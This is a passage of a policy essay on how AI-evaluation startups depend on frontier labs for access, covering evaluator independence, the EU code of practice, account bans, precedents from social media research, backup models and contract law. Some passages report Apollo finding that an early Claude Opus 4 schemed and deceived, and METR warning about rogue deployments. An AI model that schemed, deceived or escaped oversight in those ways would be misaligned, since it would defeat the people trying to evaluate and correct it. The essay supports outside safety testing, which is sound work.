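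Labs have reasons to be careful about giving outsiders access. An outsider can use log-probabilities to work out parts of a model's design, and a version without safety training could help someone plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several labs may carry knowledge from one to another without meaning to. This worry is greater with startups than with METR, because a startup may sell a product that competes with the lab's own, or belong to a rival, as Promptfoo does.

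Charnock and colleagues think labs can manage these risks with nondisclosure agreements, accounts that expire automatically and tools that let evaluators study a model without downloading it. They argue that labs could provide Level 2 access today, and their best evidence is that labs have already provided parts of it. OpenAI has let outsiders fine-tune its models and see log-probabilities, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have given government institutes in the UK and the US detailed information about their safeguards.

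They also suggest that deeper access may be worthwhile for labs because labs already accept outside assessments that no law requires. This argument is weaker, because the tests labs have volunteered for are limited, often lasting a few days, and don't show that labs would gain from giving outsiders more access. A lab might prefer a short test because it is unlikely to delay a release.

### Who designs a test and who can run it

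An evaluator with deep access still depends on the lab if the lab can withdraw that access. Adan and colleagues use "infrastructure authority" to mean control over the resources a test needs, including computing power, data, funding and access to the model, and "design authority" to mean control over what to test and how to score it. A startup that writes its own attacks on Claude has design authority, but Anthropic has much of the infrastructure authority because it can close the startup's account.

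The researchers examined twelve evaluation projects concerning Africa, carried out between late 2022 and the end of 2025. They used public documents to judge who had authority over each project's design and infrastructure, and how independent the African participants were. In two projects, by the Ugandan organisation Sunbird AI and by a group of South African universities, the African participants had authority over both and were highly independent. In four others, they had authority over the design but only some or none over the infrastructure, and were partly independent. Where outsiders controlled the infrastructure and did most of the design, African participants had little or no documented independence. Two further projects only reviewed other people's work and ran no models.

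Teams with authority over design but not infrastructure therefore never achieved more than partial independence. This follows largely from the paper's definitions, which count independence as partial when a team controls its design and publications but relies on infrastructure that somebody else can withdraw. Such a team can't score "high", however freely it works. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the link is partly built into the definitions, and they call it a documented pattern rather than a statistical result.

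The South African universities used their own computers and some paid cloud services, with no dedicated funding, so independence doesn't always require a large budget. By contrast, the team behind IrokoBench, a benchmark for African languages, combined support from five short-term sources. None of the twelve projects had secured what it would need to keep testing new models as they came out. The paper describes credits running out, but no case in which a company withdrew them because it disliked a result.

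To check whether a lack of money explained the pattern, the researchers also examined three joint testing exercises by an international network of government AI safety institutes. Most of its ten members are from rich countries. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models, while some of the others only translated prompts or checked answers. Neither Kenya nor Canada is recorded as having run a model in any of the exercises, so national income can't be the whole explanation. Canada may have chosen its role, but the documents don't show whether it did.

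Kenya's part grew from checking answers in Kiswahili in the second exercise to writing ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation in the third. But the lead institute ran those tasks and supplied the scoring tools. Automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the Kenyan team was well placed to notice errors in tools it didn't control.

In the second exercise, Singapore tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, which no lab could have switched off. Kenya still worked only with results that Singapore produced. Even when no lab controls access, participants that don't run the tests themselves depend on those that do.

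The paper doesn't study commercial testers of closed models, although its authors plan to look at outside evaluators in high-income countries. Its nearest case to a safety startup is Lelapa AI, a venture-funded South African company that used free Microsoft credits to train and test its own small language model. If Microsoft had withdrawn the credits, Lelapa could have looked for another cloud company, but a startup hired to test Claude can't switch to another model if it loses access.

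In that respect, such a startup is more like the team behind Uhura, which tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic in six African languages. The team used the companies' APIs and free credits from OpenAI, and several of its members worked for OpenAI, but it still published its own results. A startup that pays for its tokens doesn't depend on credits, but the lab can still end its access.

Startups are probably partially independent too, though the degree varies widely. METR depended on four companies for access and still published a serious warning about them. A startup may be just as free in a single project, but it is in a worse position when it wants to repeat the test on the next model, because it needs the lab to agree again.

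### What the EU code asks of labs

The EU has taken some steps towards requiring outside evaluation. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess their risks and test them adversarially, but doesn't set minimum conditions for outside access, as Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) pointed out. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, fills in some of the detail. Labs sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act.

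Labs that sign the code must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, according to Charnock and colleagues. For most evaluations, appropriate time means at least 20 business days. After a model's release, labs must also give outside evaluators access to the chain of thought and to the versions with the fewest safeguards. With that access, an evaluator could measure what the model can do without first getting past the lab's filters.

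The code lets a lab meet the standard through "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods, without saying which kinds of access each one involves. Charnock and colleagues match these phrases to their own three levels and treat Level 1 as the minimum, but they admit that others could read the code differently. For instance, they infer that evaluators should get the versions with fewer safeguards before release as well as after, because the risks and costs to the lab would be similar. A lab could argue that the code provides for this only after release.

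The code did not immediately make 20 days the norm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out about two months after the code, and its outside evaluators had at most five days.

The code also doesn't seem to give any particular startup a right to test a model. The duties that Charnock and colleagues describe fall on the lab, and they mention no procedure for an evaluator to demand access. A lab could probably meet those duties by working with METR and a government institute, without admitting any commercial testers. The code is more useful to a startup that a lab has already invited, because the startup can point to the 20-day standard if the lab offers only a week.

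## Whether dependence on labs changes what gets tested and published

A lab's power to withdraw access to its models could affect research even if the lab never used or threatened to use it against a critic. A testing company needs that access, so if it thinks a damaging report might provoke the lab, it has a reason to drop the report or tone it down.

In *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), Meredith Whittaker made a broader version of this argument about universities. Modern AI depends on data and computing power that a few companies control, so she argued that those companies can shape what academics find out about it. She compared them with the US military, which influenced academic research during the Cold War and punished people who dissented. Adan and colleagues call her account structural capture, meaning that researchers who rely on a company's infrastructure feel implicit pressure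 to avoid findings that might lose them access.

Suppose a startup earns $600,000 a year by testing one lab's model for banks. It finds a serious flaw and expects that publishing it would bring in $30,000 of new business. If it believes there is a 10% chance that the lab would close its account in response, the expected loss is $60,000, so it keeps quiet. It would publish only if it put the chance below 5%. A rumour that the lab had cut off another tester could therefore silence the startup, even if the lab would never retaliate.

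The startup would publish if the numbers were different. A testing company sells its ability to find flaws, and one that never reports any may struggle to attract clients. The startup can also tell its client and the lab about a flaw privately, and then only the public would not know.

Companies can also shape research without changing any researcher's behaviour. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, describe "industrial selection", in which a company supports researchers whose methods already suit it and then leaves them alone. Drug companies, for example, funded scientists whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe, and those scientists often became leaders in their field. Whittaker similarly complained that tech companies fund and promote their weakest critics. If a lab invited only testers who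 favour short, narrow tests, the published results could make its models look better than they are, even if every tester were honest.

### Four possible effects

Dependence on a lab could have four effects, each of which needs separate evidence. It could stop work from starting, push testers towards safer questions, lead them to soften or delay their findings, or result in the loss of their access after they publish.

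| Effect | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| Work never begun | Testers' own accounts of projects they dropped, and why |
| Work redirected to safer questions | Changes in what the same testers study when a lab changes its rules |
| Findings softened or delayed | Early drafts compared with published versions |
| Access lost after publication | Dates of reports and suspensions, with the lab's reasons |

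The main evidence on whether dependence on AI labs stops work before it begins is still the testimony that Longpre and colleagues gathered for their 2024 safe harbour proposal. They didn't count how many projects people had dropped.

More has been written about dependence redirecting research, but it is mostly prediction. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) warns that security researchers may have to reconsider using OpenAI's models, because OpenAI's terms restrict intelligence and national security uses that the company hasn't reviewed. The paper also predicts that researchers who study how AI infers emotions will have fewer models to choose from.

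*Testing the Black Box* (2026) describes a similar problem with health chatbots. To see what patients see, a researcher would have to run thousands of conversations through the chatbot's website. The company's terms, rate limits and bot detection make this difficult, and the researcher risks losing the account or receiving a legal threat. The API is easier to use, but it may lack the website's memory of earlier chats and some of its safety filters. A researcher who chooses the API to avoid these risks may therefore test a different product from the one patients use.

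Results can also go missing when researchers don't fear a lab's reaction. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can complete long chains of dependent steps, ranked 19 models but left out another frontier model because a safety filter blocked 87.8% of its runs. The model passed 90.9% of the runs the filter allowed. Counting refusals as failures would have lowered its score to about 11%, so readers can't fairly compare it with the others.

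The softening of findings is the hardest effect to document, because outsiders rarely see drafts. A lab with the right to review a report before publication can ask for changes, but that right doesn't prove that it did. Other industries offer some indirect evidence. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that drug studies funded by manufacturers more often find that the product works, and that scientists funded by tobacco companies were less likely to link second-hand smoke to lung cancer. The funded researchers may have toned down their findings, or the companies may have chosen researchers who already favored their position.

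### Testers who lost their accounts

The clearest reported case of a tester losing access after criticising an AI company involves Midjourney, which makes an image generator. In December 2023 Reid Southen, a film concept artist, found that the generator's newest version produced near copies of frames from well-known films. He posted examples online, and Midjourney revoked his access and wiped his history the same day, according to the AI critic Gary Marcus.

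Marcus and Southen then worked together and published their results in IEEE Spectrum in January 2024, under the title *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*. They say that Southen opened more accounts to finish the project and that Midjourney banned those too, without refunding his subscriptions. Soon after the first bans, Midjourney apparently added a rule against using its service to try to violate intellectual property rights.

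Criticism probably triggered the first ban, which came within hours of Southen's posts. Midjourney later changed its terms, which suggests that the old ones didn't clearly forbid what he had done. But this is the critics' own account, and a company might want to stop a user from copying film frames whether or not he publishes them. The later bans are weaker evidence of retaliation, because companies commonly ban people who come back under new accounts. None of the bans suppressed the findings, since the pair collected hundreds of examples in two weeks.

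Midjourney also banned Tim Boucher, who had accidentally discovered that it would generate nude images. According to the Daily Dot, Boucher says the company permanently deleted his account less than 24 hours after a news article described his discovery. He asked for an explanation and a refund but had received no reply when The Debrief published *Whistleblower Who Exposed Midjourney's Nude Image Generation Banned From Platform*. The timing suggests that the article led to the ban, though possibly only because it alerted Midjourney to images that seem to have broken its rules.

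Midjourney more likely banned Justin Brown, a video editor, for breaking its rules. Brown had made realistic images of politicians cheating on their wives and said he wanted to warn people about AI and blackmail, according to Harrison Dupré's *Guy Banned by Midjourney for Generating Images of Politicians Cheating*. He also said that Midjourney had banned him for making the images.

More recent cases involve frontier labs, but none clearly involves retaliation. In *How an erroneous ban led me to discover a thriving ecosystem*, chasepd, a security professional, says Anthropic closed his personal account for violating its terms but didn't say which ones. His appeal was still unresolved almost two months later. He mentions no criticism of Anthropic before the ban, and blames an automated system that mistook his security work for an attack. During his appeal, Anthropic introduced a separate appeals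 form for security professionals, so he was probably not the only one affected. He could still use Claude through OpenRouter, which resells access to many labs' models.

Anthropic also blocked some biology researchers for hiding their locations and their work. One had reached Claude from a country Anthropic doesn't serve by going through computers in the United States, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. Anthropic didn't know whether the researchers meant any harm, but they had clearly broken its rules, and the blocks had nothing to do with criticism.

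Some suspensions don't depend on what the user did. A reply in the OpenAI forum thread *Banned for no reason, terrible support* refers to a mass suspension of accounts on July 5, 2026, which OpenAI later reported as resolved. A tester who had published a harsh report on July 4 and lost their account the next day would have had good reason to suspect retaliation, even though the mass suspension would probably have been the cause.

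The number of bans makes individual cases hard to judge. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the same period and overturned 42,000 bans, or about one for every nine appeals. It doesn't publish the reasons for the bans or say how many of the users were researchers. If it had banned 100 people for criticising it, they would be less than 0.001% of the total, and nobody outside the company could find them in these figures.

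### Lessons from Twitter and Facebook

Researchers have much better data on what happens when social media companies restrict access than on what happens when AI labs do. Twitter, now X, told academics in February 2023 that it would end their free access to its API, which had supplied about 10 million tweets a month. The paid versions cost between $100 and $42,000 a month, and the cheaper ones provided less data than researchers had received for free.

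That September, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed 167 academic and civil society researchers at Reuters' request. They reported 30 cancelled projects, 47 stalled ones, 27 that had moved to another platform and 47 that were continuing, as Dang reported for Reuters in November 2023. The changes had therefore disrupted 104 of 151 projects, or 69%. The true share across all Twitter research may have been lower, because the coalition sent the survey to email lists and researchers whose work had suffered had more reason to reply.

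In the same survey, 62% of the 167 researchers said they were concerned about legal action over their data or findings. In July 2023, X had sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had published critical reports about the platform. One researcher who had been studying how people on X discussed rape moved the project to another platform, partly because of the legal risk.

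X's API changes seem to have disrupted more research than fear of lawsuits did. Samuel (2025), in *The Future of Platform Research Depends on Collective Action*, writes that most researchers who changed their plans cited fear of a lawsuit. But the original Reuters report says that most respondents blamed the API changes for cancelled or paused work, and a former employee told Reuters that X had ended free access because it urgently needed money. A price rise can therefore cause most of the disruption even when the company doesn't intend to punish critics.

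Samuel reports that the federal judge who dismissed X's lawsuit found that X had sued "to punish CCDH for criticism, and perhaps to dissuade others". A ruling like this is much stronger evidence of motive than the timing of a ban, but no similar ruling about a frontier lab seems to exist.

The number of published studies also fell. Murtfeldt, Paik and colleagues (2024), in *RIP Twitter API*, searched eight databases and found 33,306 studies that used Twitter data between 2006 and 2024. The number published each year had grown by a median of 25%, then fell by 13% after Twitter began charging. That was about 30% fewer studies than another year of 25% growth would have produced. This comparison probably overstates the immediate loss, because growth usually slows as a field gets bigger. The later loss may be larger, since many of the 2024 studies probably used data collected before the change.

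The loss of Twitter's API ended tools as well as studies. CJR's *What happened to academic research on Twitter?* (2023) reports that Indiana University's Botometer, which detected automated accounts, stopped working without it. Musk had cited Botometer's results when arguing about how many bots Twitter had.

Meta closed CrowdTangle, which tracked how posts spread on Facebook and Instagram, in August 2024. *Researchers Consider the Impact of Meta's CrowdTangle Shutdown* (Iyer, 2024) reports a survey from three months earlier in which 32 of 36 respondents expected the closure to hinder their work. Eleven had applied for access to Meta's replacement, and only four had received it. The survey was small and recorded respondents' expectations, not what happened to their projects.

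Meta's reason for closing CrowdTangle is disputed. Engadget's *Meta killed CrowdTangle, an 'invaluable' research tool* attributes the closure to the inconvenient things the tool revealed. Meta described the closure as a move to newer research tools (Euronews, 2024). The replacement excluded commercial news organisations, which had used CrowdTangle for some of their reporting, but this doesn't establish Meta's motive.

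Researchers who keep their access can still have limited independence. Meta worked with academics to study its effects on the 2020 US election, and every experiment needed its approval. The project's independent observer called this "independence by permission". Bak-Coleman and colleagues add that Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the study period without telling the public, so the academics studied a cleaner platform than usual.

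They also point out that Meta's studies tested for harms more strictly than for benefits. In one experiment, people who left the platform voted for Donald Trump 2.6% less. Chance alone would produce a difference that large only 1.5% of the time, which would normally count as significant. But the researchers were testing many outcomes, so they corrected for that, and the corrected figure of 7.6% missed the usual 5% cutoff. Meta had used a 10% cutoff in an earlier study that found benefits for users' well-being. The correction was good practice, and nobody has shown that Meta's control of access led the academics to use it. Still, the example shows that an honest choice of method can keep a harm out of the headline results.

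AI labs have even more control than social media companies in one respect. As Longpre and colleagues point out, anyone can see public posts on a social network, but a chatbot's answers are private and users usually need an account. However, a startup already pays for API access and can pass some of a price rise on to clients, which most academics couldn't do. The Twitter figures are therefore good evidence that losing access reduces research, but a poor guide to how many AI testers hold back for fear of losing it.

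### Critics who kept their access

Several evaluators have criticised labs and continued to work with them. METR's relationship with Anthropic seems to have continued after METR warned about rogue deployments, since in November 2026 METR was still estimating how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research.

Apollo went further in 2025, when it advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4 because the model schemed and deceived too often. Anthropic published that advice in the model's system card, and a few months later it let Apollo test Claude Sonnet 4.5. A lab can more easily publish a warning about a version it didn't release, but Apollo evidently didn't lose access by giving it.

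OpenAI and Anthropic criticised each other's models in a joint exercise published in August 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and both relaxed some safeguards to allow this. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with harmful requests, including questions about drugs and weapons. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in its tests for made-up facts, while OpenAI's own reasoning models answered more often but made more mistakes.

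Anthropic and OpenAI's tests of each other's models show that a lab can allow a competitor to publish unflattering results. They are weak evidence of how labs treat startups, because each company had agreed to the tests and could publish criticism of the other in return. Anthropic had also cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude before the results came out, so OpenAI had less to lose by publishing them.

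These cases show that serious criticism doesn't always end a tester's access. But METR, Apollo and OpenAI are all well known, and cutting one off after a critical report would attract a lot of attention. METR and Apollo also make a lab's safety claims more credible. A lab has less reason to tolerate an unknown company that jailbreaks its model uninvited and publishes the results.

### Studies that nobody can see

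Published work is a biased sample because it leaves out testers who were too afraid to publish. Suppose 100 testers each find a serious flaw, 40 keep quiet because they fear losing access, and 60 publish. If the lab suspends three of those 60, an observer will conclude that 95% of critics keep their access. But if the 40 were right that they faced a higher risk of suspension, the average risk across all 100 is above 5%. If the threat of suspension keeps enough critics quiet, the lab may never have to suspend anyone, and the observer will see no suspensions even though the threat is working.

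This reasoning can also make the theory too easy to believe. The published record would look the same if the 40 had given up because they ran out of money or found the work boring, so a missing study isn't evidence of fear unless someone finds out why it's missing.

Counting papers worked fairly well for Twitter because researchers had published thousands of studies and Twitter changed its rules suddenly. AI testing is growing fast, and the labs have changed their rules gradually, so the number of published tests could rise every year even if fear prevented a third of the work.

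### What this means for startups

There is good evidence that labs' rules and filters prevent some tests. Experienced testers have also said that fear of suspension affects their choices, but nobody has measured how often it does. The evidence that frontier labs punish critics is the weakest. The cases that look most like retaliation involve Midjourney, which isn't a frontier lab, and the critics in those cases weren't startups.

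Unlike the academics who gave most of this testimony, startups deliver much of their work privately to clients, so a startup could soften its public statements while giving the client a full report. The pressure is probably greatest on a company that tests one lab's model, hopes for contracts from that lab and has few other clients.

Labs hold some of the data that could settle the question. They could give an independent auditor the applications to their research and testing programmes, including rejected applications. The auditor could then check whether people who had criticised a lab got in less often than equally qualified people who hadn't. Personal connections would complicate the comparison, so the auditor would also need to know which applicants had worked with the lab before.

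Suspension logs would also help, but the auditor would need several years of them. Suppose testers publish 300 critical and 300 neutral reports about a lab in a year, and the lab suspends nine accounts within a month of a critical report and three within a month of a neutral one. If the lab treated both groups alike, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. The auditor would also have to compare testers who had sent similar requests, because those who publish critical reports may attack models harder and set off more automatic filters.

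A lab could also provide useful evidence by adopting a safe harbour. If outsiders then began testing its models on more sensitive subjects, while tests of other labs' models stayed much the same, the lab's old rules had probably limited what outsiders tested.

Only the testers can explain why they abandoned a project, and finding out would take an anonymous survey by an organisation that receives no money from labs. The survey should start from a full list of companies that sell AI testing, so that the organisers know how many didn't reply, and it should include people who have left the business. It should ask separately about price, refusals by the model, lack of time and fear of losing access, because the Twitter survey suggests that researchers can fear a company and still drop projects mainly because of cost.

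## What protects a startup: other suppliers, better contracts and the law

A startup that builds a product on a lab's model can protect itself fairly well by preparing a replacement model, but one that tests the lab's model can't replace it and so depends much more on its contract. The law gives both limited protection. A lab can usually close an account even if no court would enforce the clause it relied on, and competition law works slowly and applies mainly to dominant companies.

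### Preparing a replacement

The most direct protection is routing, which means writing the product so that it can send each request to any of several labs' models. If one lab cuts off the startup for any reason, the product can send its requests to another lab. Routing also protects the startup when a lab raises its prices or retires a model.

The software for using a backup model costs less than the upkeep. The startup has to keep separate prompts, tests and thresholds for each model and recheck them whenever a lab changes that model. It can catch problems early by also sending 5% of its live requests to the backup, which adds about 5% to its API bill if the two models cost the same.

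Using two labs makes a startup safer only if it has another model ready for each job. Suppose a monitor screens actions with one lab's cheap model and judges the suspicious ones with another lab's strong model. Without backups, the monitor fails if either lab cuts the startup off. If each lab independently had a 10% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of losing at least one would be 19%, nearly double the risk of relying on a single lab.

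Routing also fails if several labs refuse the same customer. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies share information to detect distillation that breaks their terms. The effort targets Chinese competitors, and there is no sign that the labs exchange lists of ordinary customers they have banned. But a startup that one lab accuses of distillation has some reason to worry that the others may refuse it too.

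A startup can buy the same model through a cloud company, which requires little beyond a second account and some integration work. This helps if the lab closes the startup's direct account by mistake or runs short of its own capacity. It is much less reliable if the lab objects to the startup itself, because the lab may press the cloud company to refuse the startup too. The startup also has to arrange enough capacity in advance, because other providers may not be able to add it at short notice, as Cognition's statement on Windsurf shows.

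When users bring their own keys, they are the lab's customers, so the product can survive a cutoff aimed at the startup's account. The startup loses the income from reselling tokens, and may lose users who don't want to open an account with the lab. The arrangement can fail if the lab objects to the product. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to support anyone else's attempt to build a competing product, and Anthropic could argue that a user who supplies a key is doing that. It evidently didn't take this view of Windsurf's users, who kept using Claude with their own keys.

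An open-weight model protects a startup against the most kinds of cutoff, because the developer can't disable, change or retire a copy the startup already has. The startup has to pay for computers and may get worse results. A rented server costs the same whether it is busy or idle, but a startup that has tested the model beforehand can store the weights cheaply and rent servers only after a cutoff.

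Open-weight models generally trail the best closed ones, but the size of the gap depends on the task. In Anthropic's tests after the Amazon report, the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same few flaws as Fable 5, so a code scanner might be able to fall back on an open-weight model for some of its work. The gap is probably much larger for writing difficult exploits, where Mythos 5 far outperformed even Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The gap matters less for a narrow harm filter, because the startup can fine-tune an open-weight model on its own examples.

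Open-weight models could also become less freely available. Many developers download them from Hugging Face, which the chipmaker Nvidia has agreed to buy for $12.93 billion. Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*, reports that the US Department of Justice is asking whether the deal could close off this distribution channel or tie its users to Nvidia's technology. A startup that keeps its own copy of a model's weights can continue using that version no matter who owns the site.

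These methods help a tester much less, because it needs the particular model it is testing, and routing and open weights supply a different one. It can reach the right model through cloud resale or a client's key, but the lab's usage policy still applies. The tester can run its own attack software on open-weight models, so that a suspension by one lab stops only its tests of that lab's models.

### What a cutoff costs

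The damage depends on how much notice the startup gets and how quickly it can move. If the startup earns R dollars a day, a share s of that revenue depends on the model, migration takes M days and the lab gives N days' notice, the lost revenue is

s × R × (M − N)

or nothing if N is at least as large as M.

Suppose a startup earns $20,000 a day, 40% of that revenue depends on one model, and switching to another model takes 30 days. The startup loses $8,000 for each day between losing access and finishing the switch. With five days' notice, roughly what Windsurf got, it loses 25 × $8,000, or $200,000. It loses nothing if it gets 76 days, as Cursor did, because it can finish switching before the cutoff. The table also shows the result for a startup that has prepared a backup and can switch in 10 days.

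| Notice | Loss if migration takes 30 days | Loss if migration takes 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | $240,000 | $80,000 |
| 5 days | $200,000 | $40,000 |
| 30 days | $0 | $0 |
| 76 days | $0 | $0 |

A startup would normally recover none of this under the labs' standard terms, which exclude lost revenue and profits. The true loss could be somewhat smaller, since the startup doesn't pay for requests it can't send, or much larger if clients leave for good. Even with long notice, a startup can lose out if the lab withholds new models in the meantime, as OpenAI did with Cursor.

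In the table, the backup saves $160,000 if the lab gives five days' notice or none. A backup that costs $3,000 a month to maintain, or $36,000 a year, would pay for itself on average only if the chance of such a cutoff exceeded 22.5% a year. Probably few startups face a risk that high. But a startup with $100,000 in the bank could survive a $40,000 loss and not a $200,000 one, so it may want the backup for the same reason that people insure their houses. A ready alternative is also useful without a cutoff, because it limits how far the lab can raise its price.

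Reducing the share that depends on one model also helps. If that share were 5% instead of 40%, five days' notice would cost the startup $25,000.

The formula works badly for a tester, because M has no limit. If 40% of the same revenue came from testing the lab's model, the startup would lose $8,000 a day until it regained access, or $720,000 over 90 days. Notice would let it finish the tests it had begun but would not reduce the later losses.

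### Terms worth negotiating

A wrapper should ask for at least as much notice as it needs to migrate. The notice should cover cuts in capacity, which Windsurf experienced, as well as the end of the contract. It should also cover suspensions, except in emergencies or where the law forbids the lab to continue. OpenAI accepts a similar limit on suspensions in its contract for US government customers, so the request has a precedent.

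A custom contract can also give the lab new powers. OpenAI says it typically uses custom contracts with large partners to make sure they follow its terms. Cursor's contract let OpenAI cancel after a change of control, and evidently didn't stop OpenAI from withholding Astra. A startup that has to accept such a right could ask that it apply only to buyers that train frontier models, and that the lab guarantee six months of service after the sale, including new models. A startup negotiating with Anthropic should also ask for advance consent to transfer the contract to a buyer.

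For a tester, the most valuable term is written permission to test, signed by both sides. It should state that the agreed work doesn't breach the usage policy or the competing-use clause, and whether the tester may use the results in its own products, tell its client about flaws and publish after a fixed period. Anthropic's contract requires both sides to sign any amendment, apart from the updates Anthropic makes itself, so an email from a salesperson may not be enough.

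Continuity clauses keep the service running through a dispute or a change. One might require the lab to maintain access until an arbitrator has ruled, or to keep a retiring model available until the tester finishes its current evaluation. The startup could also ask for a fixed payment for each day of wrongful suspension. In the example, $8,000 a day would be a reasonable estimate of the loss, and the startup wouldn't have to prove the amount afterwards. Buyers of ordinary software sometimes have a third party hold the source code in case the supplier fails, but no lab is likely to do the same with a closed model's weights.

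Even with a good clause, a startup may need a court to act quickly. Alexi, which uses AI to write legal research memos, licensed data from Fastcase. According to the law firm Proskauer, Fastcase ended the licence and sued, and on December 10, 2025, Alexi asked the court to preserve its access while the case continued. Alexi argued that its use of the data complied with the agreement. A startup cut off by a lab could make a similar request, but its case would be weak if the contract let the lab end the agreement on 30 days' notice.

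### Who can get better terms

Switching to another AI company may not get a startup a fairer contract. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) examined the terms of 86 generative AI tools. The overwhelming majority let the provider change the terms at any time without giving users the same right, and a substantial majority required users to bring disputes in the provider's home jurisdiction. The terms were milder in one respect, with 51% requiring arbitration, compared with 66% in an earlier study of online contracts in general. The study covered widely available tools and their ordinary users, so it is only indirect evidence about business contracts, but it suggests that one-sided terms are normal across the industry.

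The customers who do better have something the lab wants, such as the US government's large budget, SpaceX's access to developers or METR's reputation. That reputation probably helped METR keep editorial control of its public report. A new testing company has none of these advantages.

A startup can improve its position by negotiating before it builds, while it can still credibly choose another lab, and by asking for the conditions in the AEF-1 standard.

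A tester's best chance of protection may be through its clients. A bank that spends millions of dollars on Claude can ask Anthropic to let a named tester test the bank's chatbot, and to notify the bank before suspending that tester. The bank can't grant this permission itself, but Anthropic has a much stronger reason to listen to the bank than to the tester.

### Whether courts would enforce a competing-use clause

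Even if a startup can't negotiate, a court might refuse to enforce the lab's terms. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argue that this could well happen, especially with clauses against competition. They noted that model makers had suspended accounts for breaking their terms, but none had sued for damages or an order to stop.

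US courts generally enforce an agreement if the customer clicked to accept it, as API customers usually do, even if the customer didn't read the terms. Their argument is that the clause is still weak because the lab probably doesn't own what the clause protects. Copyright probably covers neither a model's outputs nor its weights, and labs such as Anthropic and OpenAI give customers any rights the labs have in the outputs. A lab that wanted to sue over a harm filter trained on its model's labels would therefore have to rely on contract law.

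Contract law in the United States is state law, and federal copyright law overrides, or preempts, state claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Courts disagree about when a contract claim meets that test. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a simple two-party contract isn't equivalent to copyright. Many courts follow that decision, and preemption is very unlikely in those courts.

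The Second Circuit took a different view in 2022. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of the site's terms. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court held that copyright law preempted its claim because the claim was really about controlling copies. Henderson and Lemley think a lab's claim over distillation would be almost the same, since the lab would be using its terms to control copies of text it doesn't own.

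A court can also ask whether enforcing a contract would interfere with the purpose of copyright law. Judge William Alsup did this in his 2024 ruling on X's suit against Bright Data for collecting and selling public posts. He found that X was trying to build a private copyright system over material that belonged to its users or to nobody, and he held that copyright law preempted the claims. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, on Eric Goldman's blog, the law professor Guy Rub welcomed this approach and pointed out that it also avoids a series of Ninth Circuit decisions that had rejected the narrower kind of preemption defence. The Ninth Circuit covers California, whose law governs Anthropic's contracts with American customers.

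Henderson and Lemley also see a double standard. Labs defend training on other people's text as fair use, then forbid others to train on theirs. If a court enforced that ban, it would deny competitors the defence the labs rely on.

Their reasoning would give a company that sells a filter trained on Claude's labels a respectable defence if Anthropic sued. But API customers pay for everything they use, and Henderson and Lemley acknowledge that a promise to pay makes preemption less likely even in the stricter courts. Alsup also said he wasn't dealing with a contract negotiated between two sophisticated parties, so a startup that negotiates custom terms could weaken its own argument that the competing-use clause is void.

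Preemption offers much less protection to an agent monitor that calls Claude and copies nothing. Its maker would have to argue that Anthropic's clause unlawfully restrains competition. US courts are more willing to strike down conditions on access than to order access. In *Crowder v. LinkedIn* (2024), a court refused to dismiss a claim that LinkedIn gave better API access to companies that agreed not to compete with it. That case is a closer match for Anthropic's clause than the copyright cases are. But the ruling only let the claim proceed, and a lab with several strong rivals has less market power than the complaint attributed to LinkedIn.

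A more recent ruling weakens the preemption argument. Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court for collecting its users' posts to train Claude, and Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that Reddit's claims were really about copyright. On March 30, 2026, Judge Trina Thompson rejected that argument and sent the case back to state court, according to Crowell & Moring's *Northern District Of California Court Holds State Tort And Contract Claims* (2026). She held that Reddit's user agreement imposed duties that go beyond copyright law. The same reasoning would help Anthropic enforce its own ban on training with Claude's outputs.

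Thompson's ruling decided which court should hear the case, not whether Anthropic had breached the agreement, and it doesn't bind other judges. No court appears to have ruled on a frontier lab's competing-use clause. Such a ruling may not come soon, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's contracts send most disputes to arbitrators, whose decisions don't bind courts in later cases.

How the startup got its data may matter more than what it trained. *License to Distill*, published by the investment firm Variant, calls Anthropic's possible claims over training itself relatively weak and predicts that disputes will focus on access. If so, a startup that uses its own paid account would be much safer than one that opens accounts under false names after a ban. Henderson and Lemley's 2024 draft says that a lab's terms bind only people who deal with the lab. If someone posts a model's answers online, a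 company that never accepted the terms doesn't breach them by training on those answers.

Even if the clause proved unenforceable, the lab could still close the startup's account. Henderson and Lemley accept that a lab may refuse anyone access to its model. The company with the filter could keep selling it, because the finished filter runs on the company's own servers, but the company with the monitor would lose the model its product calls.

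### Refusal to supply in the United States

American law generally lets a company choose its customers. The main exception comes from section 2 of the Sherman Act, which forbids gaining or keeping a monopoly by improper means. The Supreme Court has kept that exception narrow.

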